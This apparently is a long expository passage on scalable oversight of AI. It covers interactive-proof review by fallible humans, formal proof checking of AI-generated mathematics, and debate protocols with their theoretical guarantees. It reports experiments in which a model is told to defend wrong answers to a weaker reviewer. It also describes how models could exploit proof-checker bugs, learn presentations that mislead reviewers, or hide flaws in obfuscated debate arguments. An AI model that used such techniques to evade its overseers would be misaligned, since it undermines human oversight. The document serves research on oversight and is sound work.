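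Passing all 59 checks is evidence only that fewer than 5% of the steps are flawed. One bad step can ruin a proof, and an argument with a single flaw would pass every check more than 99% of the time.

### A protocol for a fallible reviewer

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what a person who makes mistakes can still guarantee. Only one model takes part, unlike in debate, where two models argue for opposing answers. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it stays fixed, so a revised answer starts a new review. The review goes as follows:

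1. The model gives its initial argument.
2. The reviewer sends a challenge, such as a request for the support behind one inference, and the model responds.
3. She carries out a check on the response and rejects the claim if the check fails.
4. If the check passes, she multiplies an evidence value, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄. Here q̄ is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes the check as she actually carries it out.
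5. She accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest rate of false acceptance she will tolerate. Otherwise she sends another challenge. If she reaches her round budget of T rounds without accepting, she rejects.

She can also ask questions just to understand the argument, but these use up rounds without adding evidence.

To find q̄, she needs two other numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. Assuming the worst, that every bungled check passes,

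q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

In the 10,000-step example, q is 0.95. If she judges both sound and flawed steps correctly 99% of the time, q̄ is 0.9505. With δ at 0.05, the evidence value must reach 20. It is still just below 20 after 59 passes, so she needs 60.

The first theorem is about soundness. If the claim is false, then whatever strategy the model follows,

Pr(accept) ≤ δ

In the proof, the evidence value is like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each check either multiplies the value by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or reduces it to zero, so the value does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The result holds even if the rounds are not independent and the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

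The second theorem is about completeness. If the claim is true and the model honest, then

Pr(accept) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

where a is the lowest probability that the model's response in a given round is adequate, and K is the number of rounds an error-free review needs, which must fit within the budget T. With 60 rounds, perfect responses and a reviewer who is right 99% of the time, this guarantees acceptance only about 55% of the time. To guarantee 90%, she could misjudge no more than about one step in 560.

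Extra checks make a reviewer less likely to accept false claims but more likely to reject true ones. Zhang and colleagues show that the workable number of checks can fall in a narrow range. In their example, which uses 20-by-20 matrices, the chance of accepting a false claim must be at most 5% and the chance of rejecting a true one at most 10%. Under their assumptions about human effort, five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both limits, but with four the reviewer accepts too many false claims, and with six she rejects too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly misses the first limit because she gets the long calculation wrong about 6% of the time. The advantage of the small checks depends on an assumed figure for how taxing that calculation is, and if the figure is halved, direct multiplication also meets both limits.

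### What each application must supply

The theorems take q, c and a as given. For Freivalds' test, algebra shows that q is one half. For other tasks, q can come from a complete list of requirements. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes. She writes out every requirement before talking to the model, so the model's answers can't change what she checks, and then draws requirements at random. If the list has 100 entries and the schedule breaks only one, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that one. If she is right 90% of the time, she would need 332 passed checks to keep δ at 5%, whereas going through the whole list would take 100. Random checks save work when flaws are common or when, as in Freivalds' test, a single check can detect an error anywhere.

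The organiser can follow up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation and still keep the guarantee if she reserves a fixed share of rounds for random draws and the model can't tell which rounds those are. But only the random draws have a guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim, so each passed check, whether random or a follow-up, adds less evidence and the review takes longer.

Finding a trustworthy value for c is harder. It has to hold for every response the model might give, including accurate but confusingly presented ones. The average success rate of a group of reviewers is not enough, because a model could learn which presentations lead people to make mistakes, much as training on simple tests led models to write programs with more tangled logic. Nobody has yet measured whether people can carry out such checks reliably. The remaining number, a, requires a model that answers adequately,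 and without such a model the protocol may reject nearly every true claim.

Even with good values for all three, the probability that an accepted claim is false can be much higher than δ. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false, and the reviewer accepts 5% of the false ones and 91% of the true ones. She accepts 45 false claims and 91 true ones, so about a third of the claims she accepts are false. An objection she cannot check can therefore still matter after a claim has passed. It doesn't change the checks' error rates, but it lowers her initial confidence in the claim, so she may need a smaller δ to compensate.

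### What two models did in place of a person

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second, usually weaker, language model takes the reviewer's place. The first model answers a question and lists subclaims that the second can challenge. The second then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks for more. The table gives the shares of wrong and of right first answers that the second model accepted unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the harder set is 513 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

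| Questions | Answering model, reviewing model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the science questions, Haiku was over four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right. Its acceptance provided no such evidence on the harder questions, because it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

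They also told Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences. When Sonnet was also told to keep its defence convincing and knew that the reviewer was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two kinds of deception, on questions that Haiku could handle.

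The simulations do not test the theorems, because the reviewing model did not choose checks at random or keep an evidence value, and it could accept an answer without challenging it. They also cannot show how often a tired or distracted person would misjudge a step.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

A proof assistant removes human error from the checking. Someone writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It would check all 10,000 steps of the earlier argument and reject the proof if any step were flawed.

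Philosophers were already arguing about proofs of this kind in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them, work that no mathematician could verify by hand.

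Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that anyone who accepts the computer-assisted argument for the four-color theorem as a proof has changed what "proof" means. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look it over and check it. In his view, mathematicians relied on what amounted to a computer experiment, so their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical. He imagined Martians who admire a mathematician called Simon so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. To him, an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

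Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. His reply resembles the ideal view of reasons, since on his account whether something is a proof does not depend on who can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that a long hand calculation also depends on an empirical belief, namely that whoever did it made no slip. Tymoczko's point still applies to the mathematicians' own justification. They believe the theorem partly because they believe that a machine worked properly, and evidence of a fault in the machine would undercut that belief.

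Proof assistants make such a fault less likely. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in the assistant Coq. The proof depends on one small kernel that many other people use and test, rather than on programs written only for this theorem, though it is no easier for a person to survey.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a far larger case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He released it as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean's developers ran the code through the checker and said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. A human reader could add little to that assurance by reading the code.

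Lean itself can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof. The post also raises the worry that AI systems will exploit such bugs. Training that rewarded a model for any code the kernel accepts would encourage this. People have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, which is a safeguard because, as Hindustan Times notes, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. As with Goldman's experts, agreement between the versions is valuable to the extent that their errors are independent.

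### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not made public, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced by giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Xena, around 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

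A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

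None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. We would expect this if formal checking works, but it is weak evidence because the three papers share a single error and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

Mathematicians have made slow progress with the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of interest, and only one had a formal verification. According to the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. These failures would help outsiders judge how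 far to trust an unverified proof, particularly if they showed how often the model had produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong.

Even the people best placed to read some of the papers cannot understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could not make sense of the paper. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The overseer receives the same kind of objection from her own model. It is hard to know how much weight to give the objection until someone has measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct proofs of this difficulty.

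### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the claim she cares about. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a count from the Xena post: of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would naturally and wrongly assume that the code proves the conjecture.

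The code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the written proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the check supports the theorem but not the argument in the paper, which people have been trying to learn from.

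In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the released Lean proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless it comes with further properties. His post is polemical, and physicists appointed to assess the proof have been more favourable. Running Lean's kernel again would not settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree that the code is correct and still disagree about whether the statement it proves is strong enough for the prize problem.

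Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines to state, however long its proof is, and mathematicians have long known how it should be stated. A statement about Yang–Mills theory depends on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of open problems written in Lean, invites contributors to report and fix statements that misstate the intended problem. The reader also has to confirm that the code adds no axioms and leaves no placeholder where a proof should be. Xena says that AI-generated code needs tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet run them systematically.

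Formal proof can let the overseer check some defeaters that she otherwise couldn't. One example is the model that derived, in billions of steps, that some attack on a program's encryption will succeed. If the model could write the derivation in Lean and a computer could finish checking it, the overseer could confirm the result, and so check her objection, without understanding any of the steps. She would need to understand only the statement being proved, including how the Lean code defines an attack and how much computing power it allows the attacker.

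A proof that passes the check could still falsely reassure the overseer. The model might prove that every message leaving through the network module is encrypted, and the proof checker would accept the proof even if a debugging tool were copying the same messages, unencrypted, into a log file. The theorem covers only messages sent through the network module, so it doesn't show that the program is secure. Finding the gap requires knowing how the program is used.

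For many outputs, no formal statement would be adequate. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgements and questions about what someone prefers, because these have no truth condition for a reviewer to check. They add that checking a quotation against its source does not show that the source is right. If a model recommends a treatment, a proof checker could verify the dose arithmetic, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the trials behind the figures apply to the patient and whether the patient would accept the side effects.

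## How critique and debate pass a model's objections to a weaker judge

The theorem about encrypted messages did not cover the debugging tool that leaked them, but a model that had read the rest of the program might be able to identify the leak. The overseer would be much safer if she could count on getting all the relevant information the models have about an output. Critique and debate are meant to give her that information even though she cannot reason as well as the models.

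### Knowing whatever the model knows

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as a safety method, has tried to define this aim. He compares a question-answering system with some other computation. The system could be the overseer plus everyone and everything she can consult, and the computation could be the model that wrote the software change. We learn what the system believes by asking it. The model may not answer honestly, so Christiano counts any belief we could reasonably infer from its behaviour. For example, if a chess program seems to be trying to win, we can infer from its moves which positions it expects to favour White.

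The system epistemically dominates the model if an observer who learns what both of them believe would go on trusting the system about every question. Let E be the observer's expectation, E_A the system's and E_C the model's. For every bounded quantity X, and any simple enough information Φ about E_A and E_C, dominance requires that

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

Suppose the overseer's system gives a change a 90% chance of being safe, while the model's behaviour implies only 40%. If the system dominates the model, an observer who sees both figures will still put the chance at 90%. This would make sense if the system already took into account the fixture behind the model's lower figure and had evidence that someone had deleted it. If the 40% figure would lower the observer's confidence, the model may have information that the system lacks.

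No single system could dominate every possible model, because models can always become more capable. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems that can use more resources for more complex computations. He calls the family ascription universal if, for every computation, some member of the family dominates it.

He does not require the system to be more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact almost always makes a person less accurate about something. The overseer who learned about the fixture lost a correct belief in this way. Dominance also depends on the observer. A company's engineers may be satisfied, perhaps wrongly, that their system knows everything the model knows, while a customer with different information may not be.

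Some computations are easier to dominate than others. If a model deduces its conclusions from a few principles, the overseer's team can test the principles against past cases and repeat the deductions. If the model simulates a room atom by atom, the simulation may contain enough information to tell whether someone in the room is about to speak, but the team can't use that information until it works out which atoms make up the person.

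The hardest computations to dominate are those that people trust only because they have worked. Training searches a huge number of possible programs and keeps one that predicts well. An argument for why it predicts well may be much harder to find than the program, too long to read, or nonexistent. The team can see from the program's record that its predictions are good, but may not be able to tell what its intermediate results mean, even if one of them is a sign that the network is under attack. Christiano thought the practical forms of debate he considered would need additional mechanisms to be universal.

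### Good actions for reasons she cannot follow

An overseer who approves only what she understands will reject some good actions. Suppose a model recommends shutting down a payment server tonight because it has detected a faint pattern in the logs. It has learned from millions of logs that this pattern tends to come before a break-in, but nobody can describe the pattern. If the overseer leaves the server running because she cannot follow the reason, the company may suffer a break-in that the shutdown would have prevented.

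In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) discuss a similar worry, that models trained to debate might be weaker than models trained without any safety method. They reply that people may not want answers nobody can explain, because the systems that produce them may be less trustworthy. They add that if a delay is acceptable, waiting for debate to produce strong models would still secure most of the benefit. A delay would be acceptable for a question about a new medicine for a mild rash, but not for one about a break-in that will happen tonight.

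The overseer can also approve an action without understanding the model's reason for it if she has her own reason. If break-ins followed 80 of the model's last 100 warnings of this kind, she has good grounds to shut the server down. Christiano's definition also requires her to take that record into account, because a system that ignored a method with a good record would not dominate the model that used it. The objection is harder to answer for actions without such a record, such as replacing the whole payment system with a new design. An overseer who insists on understanding the design will sometimes miss a real benefit, and she cannot tell how often.

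### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgement. In critique, a critic model points out a flaw in an author model's output. In debate, the author can answer, the critic can reply, and so on.

Suppose the author claims that the software change is safe because the tests passed. The critic objects that a shared fixture catches errors before they can fail a test, and quotes the lines of Monday's test code that do so. The author answers that someone deleted the fixture on Tuesday, and cites the edit history. The critic points out that the entry names a different file. The author then quotes an earlier entry in which a colleague renamed the fixture's file. The overseer only has to check whether that entry connects the old name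 to the new one. This takes her a few seconds, although she would never have traced the file herself.

A judge who hears only a critic's first objection may reject a sound answer, because the objection can itself be flawed. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might feel sure of the answer after any of these statements and be wrong. The debate therefore continues until one side believes that no further statement would change the traveller's mind.

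This rule helps with the chains of defeaters described earlier, in which each new link reverses the verdict. The models can follow the chain further than the overseer can, so they are better placed to decide when to stop. In practice, a debate also needs a length limit. Irving and colleagues note that one can ask the judge for her opinion after each statement, and that the debate is not working if her opinion is still swinging at the end.

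A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. If each of six statements could be any of ten, there would be a million possible debates, and the overseer sees one. That debate is evidence about the others only if both sides chose their best statements. In the same way, one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the score. A debater who abandons its line of argument therefore loses. If Alice proposed Alaska and then answered the suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best choice.

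Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test how much it helps an honest debater if its opponent must commit to an answer. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, which saw nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name a digit. Revealing pixels is much simpler than arguing, but a dishonest debater that can change its answer partway through would probably be harder to beat in any debate.

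In training, the models debate each other repeatedly. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to help each other deceive the judge. Nobody assigns a model the false side, and both may give the same answer. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question.

A simple report from the model is enough when the overseer merely failed to find a defeater. Debate may also help when she lacks expertise, because the models may be able to reduce the dispute to a question she can judge. For the rare memory fault, that question could be whether a sentence in the processor's manual allows two writes to happen in either order.

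Irving and colleagues go further and imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. The judge can then infer that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they do not know whether people are good at checking such inferences.

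Debate cannot replace missing evidence. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The same is true of a dispute about Wednesday's test run if nobody saved the machine's state.

Some disputes will also be too long to settle. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater for saying that a question is too hard, but only if it can defend that claim against its opponent. A critic would then gain nothing by merely asserting that there is an objection no human could follow. But if the judge accepts such defences too easily, every debate could end with the judge concluding that nobody can know the answer.

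### What perfect debaters could settle

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced her with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that a computer can answer in polynomial time. If an author may offer H an argument x to check, H can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. If a critic may then give a reply y, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

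there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 below 512 and 75 above it. Suppose the author claims that there are 173, with 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper half. The critic says that the upper count is wrong, the author splits that half in two, and the critic again picks the part with the wrong count. After ten halvings, a single number remains, perhaps 1,001, which the author has to call prime although it is 7 × 11 × 13. The judge only has to check that the counts add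 up and test one number.

The judge can do little work because the critic does so much. At each stage, the critic must identify which half contains the false count, and no known method does this quickly for very large numbers. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

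The theorem also lets the designer choose an algorithm H to suit the problem, but a designer can't choose a human judge's reasoning this way. Irving and colleagues infer that there is some threshold of judging ability above which the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are above that threshold.

### Limiting the honest side's work

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a liar may win if honesty requires exponential time and lying does not. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore limits how much computation the honest side needs. It also treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. This makes the problem harder, because the main theorems about what a single prover can prove to a weak verifier are false for computations that consult an oracle. The paper avoids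 this difficulty by having two provers compete.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post, explains the basic protocol:

1. The author writes out every step of its argument.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and consults human judgement at most once.

If a 10,000-step argument has one flawed step, an overseer who checks 59 random steps has less than a 1% chance of finding it. A critic who knows where the flaw is can point her to it, so she needs to check only that step. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest debater computes for much longer. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

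This could apply to the billion-step derivation about the program's encryption. If the model wrote out every step, and a person could judge each one separately, the critic could point to any false step. The overseer still would not follow the derivation. Her reason to believe it would be that a capable critic had every incentive to find a false step and could not show her one.

People do not always agree, so the protocol also has a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Suppose a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn proposes excluding one for a clear methodological flaw. It has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw exists. If it predicts three-quarters and the critic disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

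A long argument can magnify small errors in these predicted shares by up to a factor of K. If K is 5 and every share is off by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer is off by at most 0.005. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with K², so the protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee is also weaker, because the honest side wins at least 60% of the time instead of always. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result brings the honest side's chance of winning closer to 100%.

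The main limitation is that the author has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether every argument can be written this way. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely assume that any computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the argument impractical to write. If the slowdown squares the number of steps, an argument that takes the model a million steps would take a trillion steps in a form people can judge.

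The author could save work by writing only a short version of its argument and expanding whichever step the critic disputes. If the short version has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 that a person could judge, the author would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the critic then has to identify which of the short steps is false, and sometimes neither model can.

### Counting the bits the judge reads

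Even when only one step is in dispute, the judge has to do some reading to find and check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose the models disagree about the output of a circuit made of s simple logic gates. The author writes down the value of every gate, and the critic writes the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads the gate's claimed value and its two inputs. The number of bits she needs is therefore at most

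log₂ s + 3

For a circuit of 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, this is 23 bits. If the critic points to an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and the author wrote 1 as its value, the author loses, because an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

No protocol could do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them, and choosing at random what to read saves her at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Their bound grows with the size of the circuit, so the figure they give for a million-bit input, around 20 bits however complex the problem, is slightly too low, but even a circuit with 2⁶⁰ gates would need no more than 63.

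The number of bits is a poor measure of how hard they are to judge. Most people can learn to check a logic gate in a minute, but if the disputed step is whether a clinical trial was well designed, the judge may need medical training and a week of work to produce one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both questions that call for human judgement and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

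The judge also has to read accurately, since a mistake in the gate's number would send her to the wrong gate.

### Arguments that one error would overturn

In all of these protocols, the critic has to know which step is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for arguments that a few errors cannot overturn.

Suppose the author claims that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. A critic that doesn't know which ones are wrong can pick an entry at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding an error. If the author lists only 50 papers, the claim can be false with only one wrong entry, and the critic's chance can be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets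 the critic object that such an argument is too sensitive to errors, and the author loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit.

The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the subclaims so that the weights in every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. Each of the 66 entries gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 entries, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. The critic picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so whenever the conclusion is false, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

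The author then has to support the chosen subclaim in the same way. After d rounds, the overseer judges the one subclaim that remains, and an author who began with a false claim loses with probability at least

1/ρᵈ

If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 300 runs, with one human judgement in each, would expose it more than 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, judging all the subclaims at the bottom level would take about 970,000 human judgements.

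In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier method for the same kind of argument, gives a guarantee only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgement is a black box, the number of human judgements any protocol needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each argument, not just the worst ones.

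The requirement excludes many arguments that matter for safety. Suppose the author argues that a program is secure because none of its 300 modules has a flaw. One flawed module would make the conclusion false, so ρ is 300. If the agreed limit is 4, the author loses with this argument even if the program is secure, and a less fragile argument may not exist. A mathematical proof of 10,000 steps has the same problem.

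Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on uncertain human judgements and would fail if any of them were wrong. This is reasonable for a review of published papers, but a proof can be sound even though a single wrong step would invalidate it. For proofs, the overseer still needs a proof checker or a critic that can find the false step.

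### A judge whose answers are wrong

The four results require different things of the debaters, but each treats the judge's final answer as correct.

| Result | How it represents the judge | What the honest side must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate reaching PSPACE (2018) | A fixed algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Find the best statement, however much computing this takes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An oracle that answers questions about single steps, possibly at random | Write out the whole argument, or find a false step in it |
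| Debate query complexity | A machine that reads a few bits without error | Find the best statement, however much computing this takes |
| Instance-optimal protocol | An oracle that judges the last remaining subclaim | As author, answer every subclaim correctly; as critic, calculate the weights |

Doubly-efficient debate defines the correct verdict as the one people would reach if they judged every step of the argument, and the protocol reaches that verdict with a tiny fraction of the work. The verdict may be far beyond what the overseer could work out alone. It can still differ from what completed reasoning would support, because people might misjudge a step however long they spent on it.

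Suppose nearly all reviewers wrongly believe that a certain way of locking memory stops two processes from writing to it at once. A critic with a sound objection would narrow the dispute to the lock and still lose. Asking more reviewers would only confirm the mistake, and training on these verdicts would teach critics not to raise the objection. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimising a model will concentrate its mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

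Real judges make systematic errors, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point to evaluators' biases as one cause in *Confirmation Bias*. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or learning which questions they cannot judge reliably. The version of doubly-efficient debate with random answers allows for disagreement among reviewers, but not for an error that most of them share. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what debate can achieve when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

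*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post, suggests making people's errors part of what the models debate. The models would debate whether a procedure that decides what to ask people, and how to use their answers, is safe when it relies on those people. A critic could object that the procedure relies on reviewers' opinions about the lock, and a better procedure might have them run a test first. But someone still has to judge the critic's evidence that the reviewers are mistaken.

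The judge can also go wrong when combining answers that are all correct. If 40 of the 66 papers analysed the same survey, they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent studies. Every entry on the author's list could still be true, so the critic would find nothing wrong with any entry it picked. The mistake is in the rule "believe whatever most papers support", which the protocol requires everyone to accept before the debate begins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing protocols, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

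Critique and debate also depend on the critic's ability. If the critic is much weaker than the model it critiques, its failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that there is none. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The paper develops protocols in which a single model convinces the judge. The overseer would no longer need a capable critic, but she would still depend on human answers. According to Li and colleagues, the protocols work if the conclusion would hold despite errors in a small fraction of those answers, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure.

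Debate can greatly reduce the ability an overseer needs, but whether an output is justified still depends on that ability. The trainee would never have realised on her own that the fixture hides failures, but she can probably judge a quoted line of code that marks a test as passed after an error, and she would reach the same verdict as the experienced reviewer. If the dispute instead ends with the question of whether a rare memory fault could occur in normal use, perhaps only the experienced reviewer can answer it. The trainee could then reject a sound objection that the experienced reviewer would accept.

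## Arguments known to be flawed when no one can locate the flaw

A critic can help a less able judge by pointing out the false step in an argument. But sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a false step and neither can locate it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found, in debates between people, that a dishonest debater can often cause this on purpose.

### Physics debates between people

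The experiments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe using human experts as stand-ins for capable models. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. A judge who found the problem confusing tried to pick the right answer. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and one was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

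Debates in free text did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air trapped in it, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the step under attack. The researchers responded by splitting debates into short rounds about one disputed claim each. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which step has since come under attack, so it cannot change its meaning to protect that step.

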